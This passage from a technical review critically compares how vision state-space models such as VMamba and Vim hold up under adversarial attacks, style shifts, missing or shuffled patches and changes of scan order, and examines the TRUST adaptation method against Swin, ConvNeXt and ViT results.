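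A growing difference is not always harmful. In the numerical example, the noise grows 5.5-fold, but the signal grows far more. The paper divides the squared difference by the unsquared size of the features, so a component would also score worse just for producing larger numbers.

When DSS was trained with TRADES, adding a small module that rescales each SSM output raised its accuracy under the standard attack from 37.4% to 41.2%. Some of the benefit of attention may therefore come from rescaling the output, which doesn't require comparing patches.

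On full-sized images, Du and colleagues found VMamba more resistant than transformers to a gradient-based attack. Under attack, VMamba-B's accuracy was 33.8%, compared with 21.6% for both Swin-B and DeiT-B. They then repeated the attack, leaving out one parameter's gradient at a time. Leaving out B's gradient raised VMamba-B's accuracy to 41.8%, so the attack had been exploiting B. Leaving out Δ's gradient made the attack stronger and cut accuracy to 23.2%.

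Du and colleagues take the last result to mean that Δ defends the network. It could also mean that Δ's gradient misled the attack, in which case most of VMamba-B's lead over the transformers came from a weak attack. (Hiding A's gradient changed nothing, which they attribute to A being hard to estimate. A doesn't depend on the image, so its gradient can't help an attacker who only changes the image.)

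### Do hidden states collect the style of an image?

Two papers apply the accumulation argument to changes in image style. They study domain generalisation, in which a network is trained on several kinds of image and tested on another. Both use PACS, a dataset of 9,991 photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches in seven categories.

*DGMamba* (Long, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) suggests that hidden states accumulate and may amplify features of the style rather than the object. Its remedy weakens some components of the state when the network reads it out. Used alone, this raised VMamba-T's average accuracy on PACS from 89.4% to 90.8%. The full method, which also shuffles and swaps background patches during training, reached 91.0%.

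These results measure accuracy, and Long and colleagues illustrate the accumulation of style in the state with a diagram but don't measure it. Their remedy targets the components with the smallest retention, which forget fastest and so accumulate least. If it works for the reason they give, one would expect targeting the slowly fading components to work better. The gain is also smaller than the uncertainty about the baseline, since the paper's introduction puts plain VMamba at 87.7%.

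Guo, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *START*, trace the problem to Δ, B and C. They derive an approximate rule for the difference between two styles as the scan moves from one patch to the next:

new difference ≈ (1 + ΔA) × old difference + differences from the new patch

They conclude that the scan accumulates and amplifies style. But A is negative, so the old difference shrinks at each step, by 10% when A = −1 and Δ = 0.1. If every patch adds the same amount, the total levels off at ten times that amount. The constant signal in the numerical example builds up this way, and information about the object can too.

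Guo and colleagues did measure the differences, in the last block of VMamba. Their method alters the style of the most influential patches during training:

| Difference between styles | Δ | B | C | Output features | PACS accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VMamba-T | 1.48 | 1.52 | 2.08 | 2.97 | 89.94 |
| With START-M | 1.16 | 0.98 | 1.80 | 1.30 | 91.77 |
| With ALOFT, an earlier method | 1.37 | 1.25 | 2.33 | 1.67 | 90.89 |

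Style affects the selective parameters, and the training reduces this effect. But each figure describes a whole block, so the table can't show whether the difference grows from patch to patch. With ALOFT, the difference in the features fell by almost half while the difference in C increased, so reducing one doesn't always reduce the other.

A version of START for transformers raised DeiT-S from 85.85% to 87.05%, a gain of 1.2 points, compared with 1.8 for VMamba-T. Most of the benefit therefore doesn't depend on a scan. Without special training for new styles, Vim-S scored 87.38% and VMamba-T 89.94%, both above DeiT-S. If scans do collect style, the effect isn't large enough to make these networks score below a transformer of similar size.

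## Are scanning models more fragile when patches are missing or shuffled?

VMamba loses more accuracy than Swin when whole patches of an image are missing, but less when the same number of pixels are missing individually. ConvNeXt has no scan and shows much the same pattern, so the scan probably isn't the main cause.

The two robustness studies draw different conclusions about missing and shuffled patches, but their results conflict only on shuffling. Du and colleagues found Swin "far superior" to VMamba under patch drop, and also better when patches were shuffled. Malik and colleagues write that state-space models have "the highest overall robustness" to missing patches, with Swin ahead only under extreme loss, and that VMamba copes better with shuffling. Du and colleagues tested the original VMamba, and Malik and colleagues tested the revised one. That difference hardly matters for missing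 patches, because Malik and colleagues' own tables support Du and colleagues' finding.

### How the tests delete parts of an image

Both studies build on a test from *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021). The test divides an image into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, sets some of them to zero at random and checks whether the network still identifies the object. With half the patches removed, DeiT-S was correct on about 70% of images and ResNet-50 on 0.1%. Newer convolutional networks do far better than ResNet-50. In Malik and colleagues' version, which uses easier images, ConvNeXt-T reaches 70.1% with half the patches removed, and ResNet-50 reaches 2.4%.

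Du and colleagues added pixel drop, which deletes as many pixels as the missing patches contain but scatters them over the whole image. For ten missing patches, that is 2,560 pixels.

Malik and colleagues varied the size of the deleted pieces, but their labels are confusing. Their text describes an image "split into 16 × 16 patches", which sounds like a grid, while their table lists 16 × 16 as the patch size. Their code instructions define the patch-size setting as the number of patches.

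The labels in these tables must give the size of each patch in pixels rather than the dimensions of the grid. One setting is 1 × 1, and 10% of the patches could not be deleted from a grid that has only one. The appendix also calls its two extra settings 56 × 56 and 224 × 224, which are the grid dimensions for patches of 4 × 4 pixels and single pixels. So "16 × 16" refers to a 14 × 14 grid, as in the original test, and "8 × 8" to a 28 × 28 grid.

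### Missing patches and missing pixels

The table gives the accuracy of the four Tiny networks, in percent, with 10%, 40% and 90% of the image deleted. All four score about 97% on the undamaged images.

| Size of each deleted piece | VMamba-T | Swin-T | ConvNeXt-T | MambaVision-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 pixels | 96.5 / 90.5 / 34.8 | 96.8 / 93.4 / 47.2 | 96.5 / 81.4 / 16.7 | 96.2 / 77.0 / 2.0 |
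| 8 × 8 pixels | 87.9 / 57.3 / 0.8 | 96.4 / 90.1 / 28.5 | 86.7 / 39.1 / 0.5 | 89.6 / 29.6 / 0.2 |
| 4 × 4 pixels | 86.3 / 27.2 / 0.2 | 92.5 / 57.7 / 0.6 | 84.8 / 13.3 / 0.2 | 80.2 / 11.8 / 0.2 |
| Single pixels | 85.9 / 43.1 / 0.8 | 74.4 / 25.1 / 0.6 | 83.4 / 38.1 / 1.0 | 80.4 / 27.6 / 0.7 |

When pieces of the image are removed, Swin beats VMamba in all 81 comparisons where the pieces are 4 × 4 pixels or larger, across three network sizes and nine levels of removal. VMamba wins all 27 comparisons where single pixels are removed. Du and colleagues found the same reversal with the original VMamba.

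With 16 × 16 pieces, Swin-T leads VMamba-T by only 0.3 points when 10% of the pieces are missing, but by 4.5 points at 50% and 12.3 at 90%. That may be why Malik and colleagues credit Swin with an advantage only under extreme loss. With 8 × 8 pieces, however, Swin-T already leads by 8.6 points at 10%.

Malik and colleagues also write that VMamba consistently outperforms ConvNeXt and ViT on 16 × 16 pieces. This is true of the Tiny networks, but ViT-S beats VMamba-S at every level from 20% to 80% loss. With half the image gone, ViT-S scores 85.1% and VMamba-S 78.4%. The smaller VMamba-T scores 86.5%, so the gap between the two VMamba networks is larger than the gap between ViT-S and VMamba-S. Du and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger VMamba networks lose less accuracy under patch drop.

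The gap between patch drop and pixel drop also appears in models that don't scan, though Du and colleagues attribute it to errors accumulating along the scan. At 50% loss, the gap is 54 points for VMamba-T, which scans, and 72 for Swin-T and 44 for ConvNeXt-T, which don't.

### Why the order reverses

Much of the reversal probably comes from Swin's small 4 × 4-pixel starting patches. If the deleted pieces are at least that large, each patch is either intact or entirely blank, and attention can give the blank ones little weight. If the test instead deletes 10% of individual pixels at random, only about 19% of patches (0.9¹⁶) remain intact, which leaves Swin with little undamaged input.

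With its 16 × 16 patches, ViT should run into trouble with larger pieces than Swin does. Its scores fit this, as the comparison at 10% loss shows:

| Size of each deleted piece | 16 × 16 patches left intact | ViT-S accuracy (%) | 4 × 4 patches left intact | Swin-T accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 pixels | 90% | 95.4 | 90% | 96.8 |
| 8 × 8 pixels | 66% | 88.9 | 90% | 96.4 |
| 4 × 4 pixels | 19% | 82.2 | 90% | 92.5 |
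| Single pixels | almost none | 76.3 | 19% | 74.4 |

VMamba and ConvNeXt are exceptions to this rule. Both start with 4 × 4 patches, yet lose about nine or ten points when the pieces shrink from 16 × 16 to 8 × 8 pixels. Convolution may be the reason, because the filters in both networks give each neighbour a fixed weight, whether or not it is blank. Swin has no such filters between its patches.

For the same missing area, halving the width of the missing pieces roughly doubles the total length of the borders between blank and intact areas. With single pixels, though, a filter can average over the gaps because most of the surrounding pixels remain. This could explain why VMamba-T does better when an image is missing 40% of its pixels individually than when it is missing 40% of its 4 × 4 pieces. The explanation is incomplete, since at 10% loss VMamba-T's accuracy barely changes between 8 ×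 8 pieces and single pixels.

### When the missing patches cover the object

Random patch drop removes patches from both the object and the background. Salient patch drop first removes the patches that matter most for recognising the object. Malik and colleagues chose these with DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels, whose attention tends to pick out the main object. The percentages are shares of DINO's attention rather than of the image's area. Naseer and colleagues note that half of the foreground information may lie in only a tenth of the pixels.

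| Accuracy (%), T / S / B | 50% salient drop | 90% salient drop |
|---|---|---|
| VMamba | 91.0 / 89.6 / 92.7 | 43.9 / 35.4 / 50.9 |
| Swin | 90.2 / 92.7 / 93.0 | 46.4 / 49.6 / 51.8 |
| ConvNeXt | 88.2 / 90.1 / 92.6 | 33.8 / 35.0 / 46.5 |
| MambaVision | 85.0 / 87.9 / 89.8 | 22.3 / 29.2 / 35.1 |

VMamba comes much closer to Swin here. VMamba-B stays within a point of Swin-B at every level, and VMamba-T is slightly ahead of Swin-T up to 50%. Only VMamba-S falls well behind. Malik and colleagues write that both VMamba and MambaVision outperform ConvNeXt on this test, but in their table MambaVision never beats the ConvNeXt of the same size.

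The arrangement of the missing patches may matter as much as their number. Randomly dropping half the patches reduces Swin-T to 91.1%, about the same as 50% salient drop. VMamba-T is 4.5 points behind Swin-T under this random drop but 0.8 points ahead under the salient one, while ConvNeXt-T's deficit shrinks from 21 points to 2. Patches on an object tend to lie together, so salient drop should leave fewer separate holes. If that is why VMamba-T does better, it helps ConvNeXt-T, which has no scan, even more.

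### Information lost along the scan direction

Malik and colleagues also designed a test for scanning itself, in which they removed parts of the image along the scan direction instead of deleting patches at random. In the first version, they removed a growing share of each patch's pixels, up to a maximum at the last patch. They varied this maximum from 10% to 100%. In the second version, the loss peaked halfway along the path, and in the third, they deleted whole patches in sequence. They repeated the tests in all four of VMamba's scan directions.

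VMamba and ConvNeXt did best, and VMamba-T and VMamba-S generally beat the other networks of their size. Swin and MambaVision did worse, and ViT did poorly.

The first two versions resemble pixel drop because they leave many patches partly damaged. VMamba and ConvNeXt also beat Swin under pixel drop, so their success here may not be due to the direction of the loss. VMamba scans in both directions, so damage at the end of one path is at the start of the reverse path. ConvNeXt has no scan direction and does about as well. The test is therefore not evidence that VMamba is especially sensitive to where the damage lies on its path.

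### Shuffled patches

Shuffling keeps every pixel but cuts the image into equal pieces and rearranges them at random. Du and colleagues report that VMamba-T and VMamba-S fall noticeably behind Swin once the grid is finer than 2 × 2, and that the accuracy of their larger networks drops sharply beyond 4 × 4. Malik and colleagues' results look different:

| Accuracy (%), T / S / B | 16 pieces | 64 pieces | 256 pieces |
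|---|---|---|---|
| VMamba | 91.7 / 93.3 / 94.3 | 73.7 / 73.7 / 80.8 | 15.5 / 13.8 / 22.5 |
| Swin | 90.7 / 91.9 / 92.8 | 76.6 / 75.5 / 80.1 | 25.8 / 12.8 / 21.1 |
| ConvNeXt | 90.0 / 91.7 / 93.1 | 63.3 / 64.8 / 69.4 | 7.6 / 5.5 / 8.0 |
| MambaVision | 91.1 / 92.4 / 93.5 | 63.6 / 68.9 / 73.9 | 3.5 / 5.1 / 4.6 |
| ViT | 68.0 / 81.2 / 87.9 | 19.1 / 45.2 / 55.5 | 1.0 / 3.1 / 5.0 |

VMamba-T is one point ahead of Swin-T with 16 pieces but ten points behind with 256. The larger networks don't repeat this pattern, as VMamba-S trails Swin-S only with 64 pieces and VMamba-B leads Swin-B at every level. VMamba wins 15 of the 18 comparisons across six levels and three sizes. However, many of its leads are small, and with 5,000 images a one-point difference could be partly due to chance.

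The two studies could disagree because they used different versions of VMamba, and the revision replaced much of the block around the scan. Their finest grids also differ. Du and colleagues' finest grid is 14 × 14, and its 16 × 16 pixel pieces line up with every network's patches. Malik and colleagues' finest grid has 256 pieces, each 14 pixels wide, so the cuts run through many of the 4 × 4 pixel patches that Swin and VMamba use. Neither difference clearly explains why the studies also conflict on coarser grids.

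ViT does far worse than VMamba when patches are shuffled, even though VMamba, unlike ViT, has no position embeddings and learns where patches are from the scan order. One reason may be that most of Malik and colleagues' grids also cut through ViT's larger patches.

A high score on shuffled images isn't always a good sign. Naseer and colleagues point out that a network relying only on texture could still do well after an object loses part of its spatial structure. VMamba's lead over ConvNeXt on this test could therefore mean VMamba depends less on overall shape.

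### Do gaps break the continuity of the scan?

Du and colleagues suggest two reasons why patch drop hurts VMamba. Missing patches damage the structure of the image, which affects every network, and they may also break the continuity of the scan. Each hidden state depends on the patches before it, so a gap could disrupt everything that follows.

However, a dropped patch is blanked but keeps its place in the scan, and its step size determines how much of the earlier state is kept.

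In *Exploring Token Pruning in Vision State Space Models*, Zhan, Kong and colleagues (2024) tried to make Vim faster by discarding its least important tokens partway through the network. A pruning method designed for transformers, which closes the gaps in the sequence after each removal, lowered accuracy by more than 68 points in Vim-S and 1.4 points in ViT-S. Further training brought Vim-S back to 74.8%, 5.7 points below the unpruned model.

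To fix this, Zhan and colleagues keep the empty positions in the sequence. Suppose the network removes three patches between two others. If the gap is closed, the second remaining patch comes one step after the first, so with the earlier example value of Ā = 0.905 the state would keep 90% of the first patch's contribution. If the empty positions stay, the state decays over all four steps and keeps 67%. When they chose the tokens with their own measure of importance and trained the network further, Vim-S reached 75.4% without the empty positions and 78.8% with them. The same change raised PlainMamba-L3, another scanning network, from 79.3% to 81.7%.

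These results show that a trained scan depends on the distance between patches. But an obstruction in front of a camera doesn't change that distance, so the results support Du and colleagues' explanation only indirectly.

The comparison with ConvNeXt is evidence against the idea that scanning makes models more fragile. ConvNeXt-T has no sequence to interrupt, yet it scores 16 points below VMamba-T when half the 16 × 16 patches are missing. MambaVision-T, which scans in only some of its layers, scores even lower, at 61.8%, although its attention layers should help it relate patches across gaps. MambaVision-T is an imperfect test because it mixes different token mixers, but the drop in accuracy clearly doesn't grow with the amount of scanning in a network.

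Swin is the outlier in these tests, and it also has an advantage over ConvNeXt, which has no scan. *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing* (Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on computer-generated scenes in which one object moves in front of another, and counted how many correct predictions stayed correct. They performed about equally under mild occlusion, and Swin did better under severe occlusion.

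In an attack that targets one patch at a time, VMamba-T was most vulnerable near the centre of the image. Du and colleagues suggest that this is because its scan ends there, but VMamba's four scan paths begin and end at the corners and reach the central patches about halfway along. A simpler explanation is that the main object in an ImageNet photograph is often near the centre.

Training can change a network's robustness to missing patches even when its token mixer stays the same. *Hardwiring ViT Patch Selectivity into CNNs using Patch Mixing* (2023) trained ConvNeXt on images that contained patches from other images. This made ConvNeXt more robust to patch drop on a 14 × 14 grid, and in some cases more robust than all the other networks tested. In *TransMix* (2021), a different way of mixing training images made DeiT-S more robust at every level of patch drop, especially when more than 70%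 of the image was missing. Differences in robustness between published VMamba and Swin networks may therefore come partly from differences in training.

### Which real faults do these tests resemble?

Patch drop most closely resembles an object blocking the view, dirt on the lens or missing blocks in a damaged video stream. Ruiz and colleagues call patch removal "a convenient but not fully realistic proxy for occlusion". Real obstructions have their own colours and textures and usually cover one connected area instead of many scattered squares.

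ImageNet-C's spatter corruption, which simulates rain or mud on the lens, is a partial check on the patch-drop results. Of the 19 corruption types, it is the only one on which Swin makes fewer errors than VMamba at all three sizes. Swin's error scores relative to ResNet-50 are 32.7, 23.8 and 22.9, compared with 33.1, 28.6 and 24.3 for VMamba. The direction matches the patch-drop results, but the gaps are much smaller than under heavy patch drop.

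The content of the damaged area also matters. Guo, Stutz and Schiele (2023), in *Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers by Reducing Sensitivity to Patch Corruptions*, found that random noise in about 10% of patches severely reduces the accuracy of vision transformers. Du and colleagues filled a single patch with a pattern computed to mislead the network. VMamba-T's accuracy fell from 83.1% to 50.7%, Swin-T's from 81.5% to 40.3% and DeiT-S's from 81.4% to 6.6%, while Vim-S retained 63.5% accuracy. Swin's advantage on blank patches therefore doesn't extend to this attack, which other researchers developed for vision transformers.

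Pixel drop resembles dead pixels on a sensor or impulse noise, which turns random pixels black or white. VMamba also beats Swin on ImageNet-C's impulse noise, scoring 44.6, 31.9 and 39.7 against Swin's 63.8, 48.6 and 48.7 (lower is better). But MambaVision, which beats Swin at every size when up to 40% of pixels are missing, does much worse than Swin on impulse noise, scoring 93.0, 84.2 and 75.7.

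Gradual loss along the scan direction could represent an image that fades towards one side, though real fading usually darkens pixels instead of deleting some. Shuffling has no close counterpart among ordinary camera faults. A damaged video stream may misplace a few blocks but rarely rearranges the whole picture.

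## Does the order of the scan matter?

On clean images, VMamba reaches about the same accuracy whichever scan path its designers train it on, though some other tasks are more sensitive to the choice. Changing the path after training usually does much more harm. For corrupted images, the main evidence comes from TRUST, the method for adapting VMamba during use, where reordering the scan accounts for 2.7 points of a 17.4-point accuracy gain.

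Researchers have changed the scan order in three ways. Some train a new network for each scan path, which shows whether one path is better than another. Others train a network on one path and test it on a different one, which shows how much it depends on the path it was trained on. In VMamba, researchers can also keep all four paths but swap the parameters used for each, for example by applying the parameters trained on left-to-right scans to a bottom-to-top scan. Unlike patch shuffling, these tests leave every patch in its place in the image.

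### Why a scan depends on order

Self-attention gives the same result whatever order the patches arrive in. Kutscher, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *REOrdering Patches Improves Vision Models*, write this as

Attn(PX) = P Attn(X)

where X holds the patches and P is any reordering of them. Reordering the input only reorders the output in the same way. If each patch keeps its own position embedding, a vision transformer's answer doesn't change.

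A scan's answer does. Suppose it reads two patches from an empty state. If patch 1 comes first, the final state is

Ā₂ B̄₁ x₁ + B̄₂ x₂

and if patch 2 comes first, it is

B̄₁ x₁ + Ā₁ B̄₂ x₂

The later patch's step size, Δ, determines how much the earlier patch's contribution to the state fades. With A = −1, Δ = 0.1 for patch 1 and Δ = 2 for patch 2, the state keeps only 13.5% of patch 1's contribution when patch 1 is scanned first. If the order is reversed, it keeps 90.5% of patch 2's.

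VMamba's four scan paths reduce the dependence on scan order, because each patch comes before any other patch as often as after it. The small convolution before the scan doesn't depend on the path.

### Training a network on another path

*Visual Attention Exploration in Vision-Based Mamba Models* (2025) trained VMamba from scratch on ImageNet with three new scan paths: a diagonal path, a spiral, and the Morton order, which follows a repeating Z shape that keeps small blocks of patches together. After 400 epochs, every version reached at least 82% accuracy, about the same as the original.

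The path may matter so little because one block can supply information that another misses. In the paper's maps of the original VMamba, a patch draws mainly on its own row and column in some blocks and more on the rest of the image in others.

Kutscher and colleagues found a larger effect. They trained networks with six scan orders: rows, columns, diagonals, a spiral, a snake (rows in alternating directions) and a Hilbert curve, which folds back on itself to keep nearby patches close together. Their Mamba network did worse with every order except rows and columns, on both ImageNet and satellite images.

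However, that network already scans in four directions, and Kutscher and colleagues rearranged the patches before those scans. With the Hilbert order, the network therefore ran its usual row and column scans over a scrambled grid, and most of those scans did not follow the Hilbert curve. Column order only swaps the grid's rows and columns, so the network still scans along the same four paths, which would explain why column order did no harm. Kutscher and colleagues suggest that matching the scan directions to the new order might reduce the loss.

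A scan order can also be learned during training. The REOrder method gives each patch position a score, sorts the positions by score, and then uses reinforcement learning to adjust the scores so that the network classifies better. All images share the resulting order. REOrder raised the Mamba network's accuracy by 2.2 points on average on ImageNet and by 9.3 points on satellite images.

REOrder's biggest gains, 3.0 points on ImageNet and 13.4 on satellite images, were over the Hilbert and diagonal orders, which suited the network poorly. Some of the gain may come from starting training with the ordinary row order. All the networks trained for only 100 epochs with little augmentation, and the vision transformer reached just 37.5% on ImageNet. The effects may differ in size for networks with accuracies above 80%.

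### Why two segmentation studies disagree

Two larger comparisons, both of segmentation, came to opposite conclusions. *Rethinking Scanning Strategies with Vision Mamba in Semantic Segmentation of Remote Sensing* (Zhu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compared networks trained with 22 scanning strategies on three sets of aerial and satellite images and found no strategy better than the rest. *Flatten Wisely* (Hardan, Elshenhabi and colleagues, 2025) compared networks trained with 21 strategies to find tumours and stroke damage in brain MRI scans, and concluded that order matters a great deal.

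Both studies kept computation equal across strategies, so a strategy with one path repeats it to fill all the available scans (eight in the aerial study and four in the MRI study). The table shows the worst and best strategy on each dataset. The aerial scores are mean intersection over union, and the MRI scores are Dice scores (another measure of overlap) out of 100.

| Dataset | Worst | Best | Difference |
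|---|---|---|---|
| Vaihingen (aerial) | 74.2 | 75.6 | 1.4 |
| Potsdam (aerial) | 82.3 | 83.7 | 1.3 |
| LoveDA (satellite and aerial) | 45.8 | 47.9 | 2.1 |
| BraTS 2020 (tumours) | 63.9 | 75.3 | 11.4 |
| LGG (tumours) | 62.4 | 74.6 | 12.2 |
| ISLES 2022 (strokes) | 55.1 | 82.0 | 26.9 |

Zhu, Fang and colleagues attribute the small differences between scan orders to chance in training, and their results support this. One pair of snake-like paths was the best strategy on Vaihingen and the worst on Potsdam. On LoveDA, scores for the four plain row and column scans ranged from 46.3 to 47.5, even though images taken from above have no natural top or bottom.

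Hardan and colleagues used a Friedman test to check whether the scan strategies rank similarly across datasets. They found χ² = 43.9 with 20 degrees of freedom (p = 0.0016), so rankings this similar would be unlikely if all the strategies were equally good. The same test on the aerial results gives χ² of about 18 with 21 degrees of freedom (p ≈ 0.6), which is no evidence of a consistent ranking.

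Order therefore probably has some effect in the MRI study. But the Friedman test uses only ranks, so it doesn't show that the choice of path causes a 27-point difference. That range comes from a single dataset with 37 test patients, and the paper gives one result per strategy. On the same dataset, scanning from left to right scored 64.3 and scanning from right to left scored 81.5. A brain is nearly symmetrical, so chance in training probably explains much of this 17-point difference.

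Hardan and colleagues argue that the best paths keep neighbouring patches together. This fits the poor results for diagonal paths, where consecutive patches touch only at their corners, but not the results for snake paths. A horizontal snake scored only 58.8 on the stroke images, even though it never jumps across the image as a plain row scan does at the end of every row.

Combining directions seems to protect against a bad choice of path. With all four row and column directions, the MRI network scored 73.1, 82.0 and 74.6 on BraTS, ISLES and LGG, compared with averages of 72.9, 75.9 and 70.3 when it used the same directions one at a time. In the aerial study, however, the combination scored within 0.1 points of the average for its separate paths on every dataset. Zhu, Fang and colleagues note that VMamba's four paths beat one by only 0.3 points on ImageNet.

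The task may explain the rest of the disagreement. Patches of the same category look similar in an aerial image, so their order may add little information. A stroke or tumour may cover only a few patches, and the MRI networks had 77 to 259 training patients per dataset. ImageNet's training set is much larger, which may let a network learn to use almost any reasonable scan path.

### Changing the path after training

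Choi, Kim and Kim (2025), in *MambaEye*, show how much a trained network can depend on its path. Their network reads patches of 16 × 16 pixels from random places in the image, in a single one-way scan. With each patch, it receives an embedding of the distance and direction from the previous one. They then tested the trained network on nine scanning patterns, using clean images at several sizes and up to 4,096 patches per image:

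| Path during testing (accuracy, %) | 224 × 224 | 512 × 512 | 1024 × 1024 | 1536 × 1536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random places, as in training | 73.5 | 74.9 | 73.7 | 67.0 |
| Random order over a fixed grid | 60.3 | 73.6 | 73.8 | 66.6 |
| Large regular jumps over the grid | 66.4 | 73.6 | 73.3 | 67.7 |
| Rows, columns, snakes, diagonals, spiral or Hilbert curve | 52 or less | 52 or less | 28 or less | 13 or less |

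Choi and colleagues conclude that the network needs information from distant parts of the image early in the scan. Paths between neighbouring patches instead fill the hidden state with information from one area. At the largest image size, 1536 × 1536 pixels, many of these paths also stop before covering all 9,216 patches. That can't be the full explanation, because the paths do cover all 4,096 patches of a 1024 × 1024 image.

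Another likely cause is the mismatch between training and testing. Training on random jumps almost never includes a long series of small, regular steps. Choi and colleagues didn't train a version on row scans, so their results don't show that random paths are better in general. The network works well with new random paths, as the standard deviation of its accuracy over five runs was less than 0.1 points.

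A scan with a symmetrical design can also be unaffected by a change of order. *Learning Dynamic Evidence Routes for Vision Transformer Probing* (2026) trained small classifiers based on S4, an SSM with fixed parameters, on features from a frozen vision transformer. The versions with four paths use the same parameters on each path and average the outputs. If the set includes the reverse of every path, as VMamba's does, reversing the patch sequence only swaps the paths, so the average and the predictions stay the same.

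### Turning the image under the path

Rotating an image indirectly changes the order in which its patches are scanned, because the scan path stays fixed while the patches move. *Partial Ring Scan* (Hsieh, Peng et al., 2026) tested 15 existing scanning networks this way. When images were rotated by 60 degrees, VMamba's accuracy fell from 82.6% to 80.6% and Vim's from 80.5% to 78.6%. The other networks lost between 1.1 and 1.9 points.

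The paper's own network, PRISMamba, fell only from 84.5% to 84.4%. It groups patches into rings around the centre of the image, scans each ring and averages the result, then runs a second scan from the inner rings to the outer ones. Rotating the image moves patches around their ring but not into another ring.

Hsieh and colleagues take this as evidence that fixed paths are fragile, but they compared only scanning networks. The usual loss could therefore come from the tilted objects and blank corners, which would also affect a transformer or convolutional network. PRISMamba also changes more than the order, since its ring scans give every patch on a ring the same output. Rotation isn't one of ImageNet-C's corruptions.

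In a second test, Hsieh and colleagues blanked out one square region of the image. VMamba lost 0.3 points with one square size and 0.9 with the other, while PRISMamba lost 0.1 and 0.4. The table's caption implies that the larger square caused the smaller loss, but the text describes the opposite, so the labels are probably wrong.

### Swapping VMamba's parameter sets

Call VMamba's four paths a (left to right), b (top to bottom), c (right to left) and d (bottom to top), and let F₁ to F₄ be the scans with their trained parameters. The normal output is

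y = F₁(a) + F₂(b) + F₃(c) + F₄(d)

Swapping the first and last paths, for example, gives

y = F₁(d) + F₂(b) + F₃(c) + F₄(a)

There are 24 such arrangements, and TRUST uses several of them. Dastani and colleagues say they change the order in which the network processes the patches, so that a corrupted patch doesn't always enter the scan at the same step. This is true for each set of parameters, but the network as a whole still uses the same four paths, and each patch keeps its four positions.

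Their paper also describes the four directions as using a shared SSM. If F₁ to F₄ were identical, all 24 arrangements would give the same sum, just as reversing the sequence had no effect on the S4 classifiers. But the arrangements give very different results, so each direction must have its own parameters, as in the Hugging Face version of VMamba.

Dastani and colleagues measured the effect with entropy, which is low when the network strongly favours one category and high when it spreads its prediction over many. With 1,000 categories, the highest possible value is 6.91. The table gives the average entropy for several arrangements on ImageNet-C and on the ordinary photographs of ImageNetV2:

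| Arrangement | What changes | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| abcd | nothing | 2.24 | 4.06 |
| abdc | c and d swap | 2.43 | 4.48 |
| adcb | the two column directions swap | 2.57 | 4.52 |
| dbca | a and d swap | 2.21 | 4.53 |
| bcda | all four move | 6.07 | 6.67 |

On ImageNet-C, predictions with the normal arrangement are about as uncertain as an even guess among 58 categories, which rises to roughly 790 with bcda. Swaps also make predictions much less certain on ordinary photographs, where the worst arrangement raises the entropy from 2.24 to 6.33, so the sensitivity is not specific to corruption.

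Low entropy doesn't guarantee a correct answer, but accuracy was also better with the trained arrangement. Dastani and colleagues tested an adapted network on CIFAR10-C, a corrupted version of the CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy was 77.5% with the trained arrangement, 74.2% to 75.7% when one pair of directions was in the wrong place, and 71.6% when two pairs were.

### How TRUST adapts to corrupted images

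TRUST updates VMamba while it classifies corrupted images, without using their correct labels:

1. It ranks the 24 arrangements by entropy and keeps the six with the lowest values.
2. For each of these, it classifies a batch of 128 images and treats its own top answers as the correct labels (pseudo-labels). It then adjusts the SSM parameters slightly to make those answers more likely.
3. It saves the parameters after each adjustment and averages the six versions.
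4. It returns to the normal arrangement and classifies the same batch again with the averaged parameters.

The next batch starts from the updated network. Dastani and colleagues reset it only when they move to another type of corruption.

The TRUST paper tests its method on the 15 main corruption types of ImageNet-C at severity 5. It compares TRUST with methods including Tent, which adjusts a network's normalisation layers to make its predictions more confident, and SHOT, which also encourages variety among the predictions.

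| Method | What it updates | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | nothing | 38.7 |
| Tent | normalisation layers | 41.7 |
| SHOT | feature extractor | 41.7 |
| TRUST | normalisation layers | 44.8 |
| Tent | SSM parameters | 44.3 |
| TRUST without permutations | SSM parameters | 53.4 |
| TRUST | SSM parameters | 56.1 |
| TRUST, reset after every batch | SSM parameters | 39.9 |

Adapting the SSM parameters without permutations accounts for 14.7 of the 17.4 points gained, or 84%. The permutations add the other 2.7. TRUST is therefore mainly evidence that VMamba can adapt to a corruption, and only weak evidence that the scan order causes its errors.

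The choice of parameters isn't the whole explanation either. When Tent updates the SSM parameters instead of the normalisation layers, accuracy rises by only 2.6 points. TRUST without permutations scores 9.1 points higher than this version of Tent, so pseudo-labels or other details of the procedure must matter too. The choice of parameters still matters, since the full TRUST procedure reaches only 44.8% when it updates the normalisation layers.

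Nearly all of TRUST's improvement depends on keeping the updates from one batch to the next. If the network resets after every batch, TRUST gains only 1.2 points, and the version without permutations gains 0.2. The method would therefore suit a long run of similar images, such as those from a camera that stays in fog for an hour, better than a stream in which the type of corruption changes every few images.

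The permutations raise accuracy by an average of 3.6 points on noise and 4.0 on blur, and by 4.7 points on low contrast. They add only about half a point on the four weather corruptions, and they lower accuracy on brightness by 0.3 points.

### Do the permutations themselves help?

The extra 2.7 points may not all come from changing the arrangement. With six arrangements, TRUST adjusts the parameters six times per batch, while the version without permutations presumably adjusts them once. If all six adjustments moved the parameters equally far in the same direction, averaging the parameters obtained after each one would still move them as far as three and a half adjustments.

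Dastani and colleagues tried to rule this out on CIFAR10-C. Repeating a single arrangement several times and averaging the resulting parameters gave 69.6% accuracy, compared with 75.6% for different arrangements. But TRUST without permutations scores 74.2% on the same dataset. There is no obvious reason why repeating the update should lower accuracy by 4.6 points, especially since extra rounds of adaptation improved the full method. The control may have used other settings, so it doesn't settle the question.

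Averaging the predictions from the different scan arrangements, instead of their parameters, reached 68.1%. This is above the unadapted network's 65.9% but well below TRUST, so using several versions of the scan doesn't by itself account for TRUST's full gain.

The choice of arrangements matters a great deal. When Dastani and colleagues used TRUST to adapt VMamba with the highest-entropy arrangements, accuracy on CIFAR10-C fell to 53.4%, 12.5 points below the unadapted network. A badly mismatched arrangement produces poor predictions, and TRUST then trains the network on them as if they were correct.

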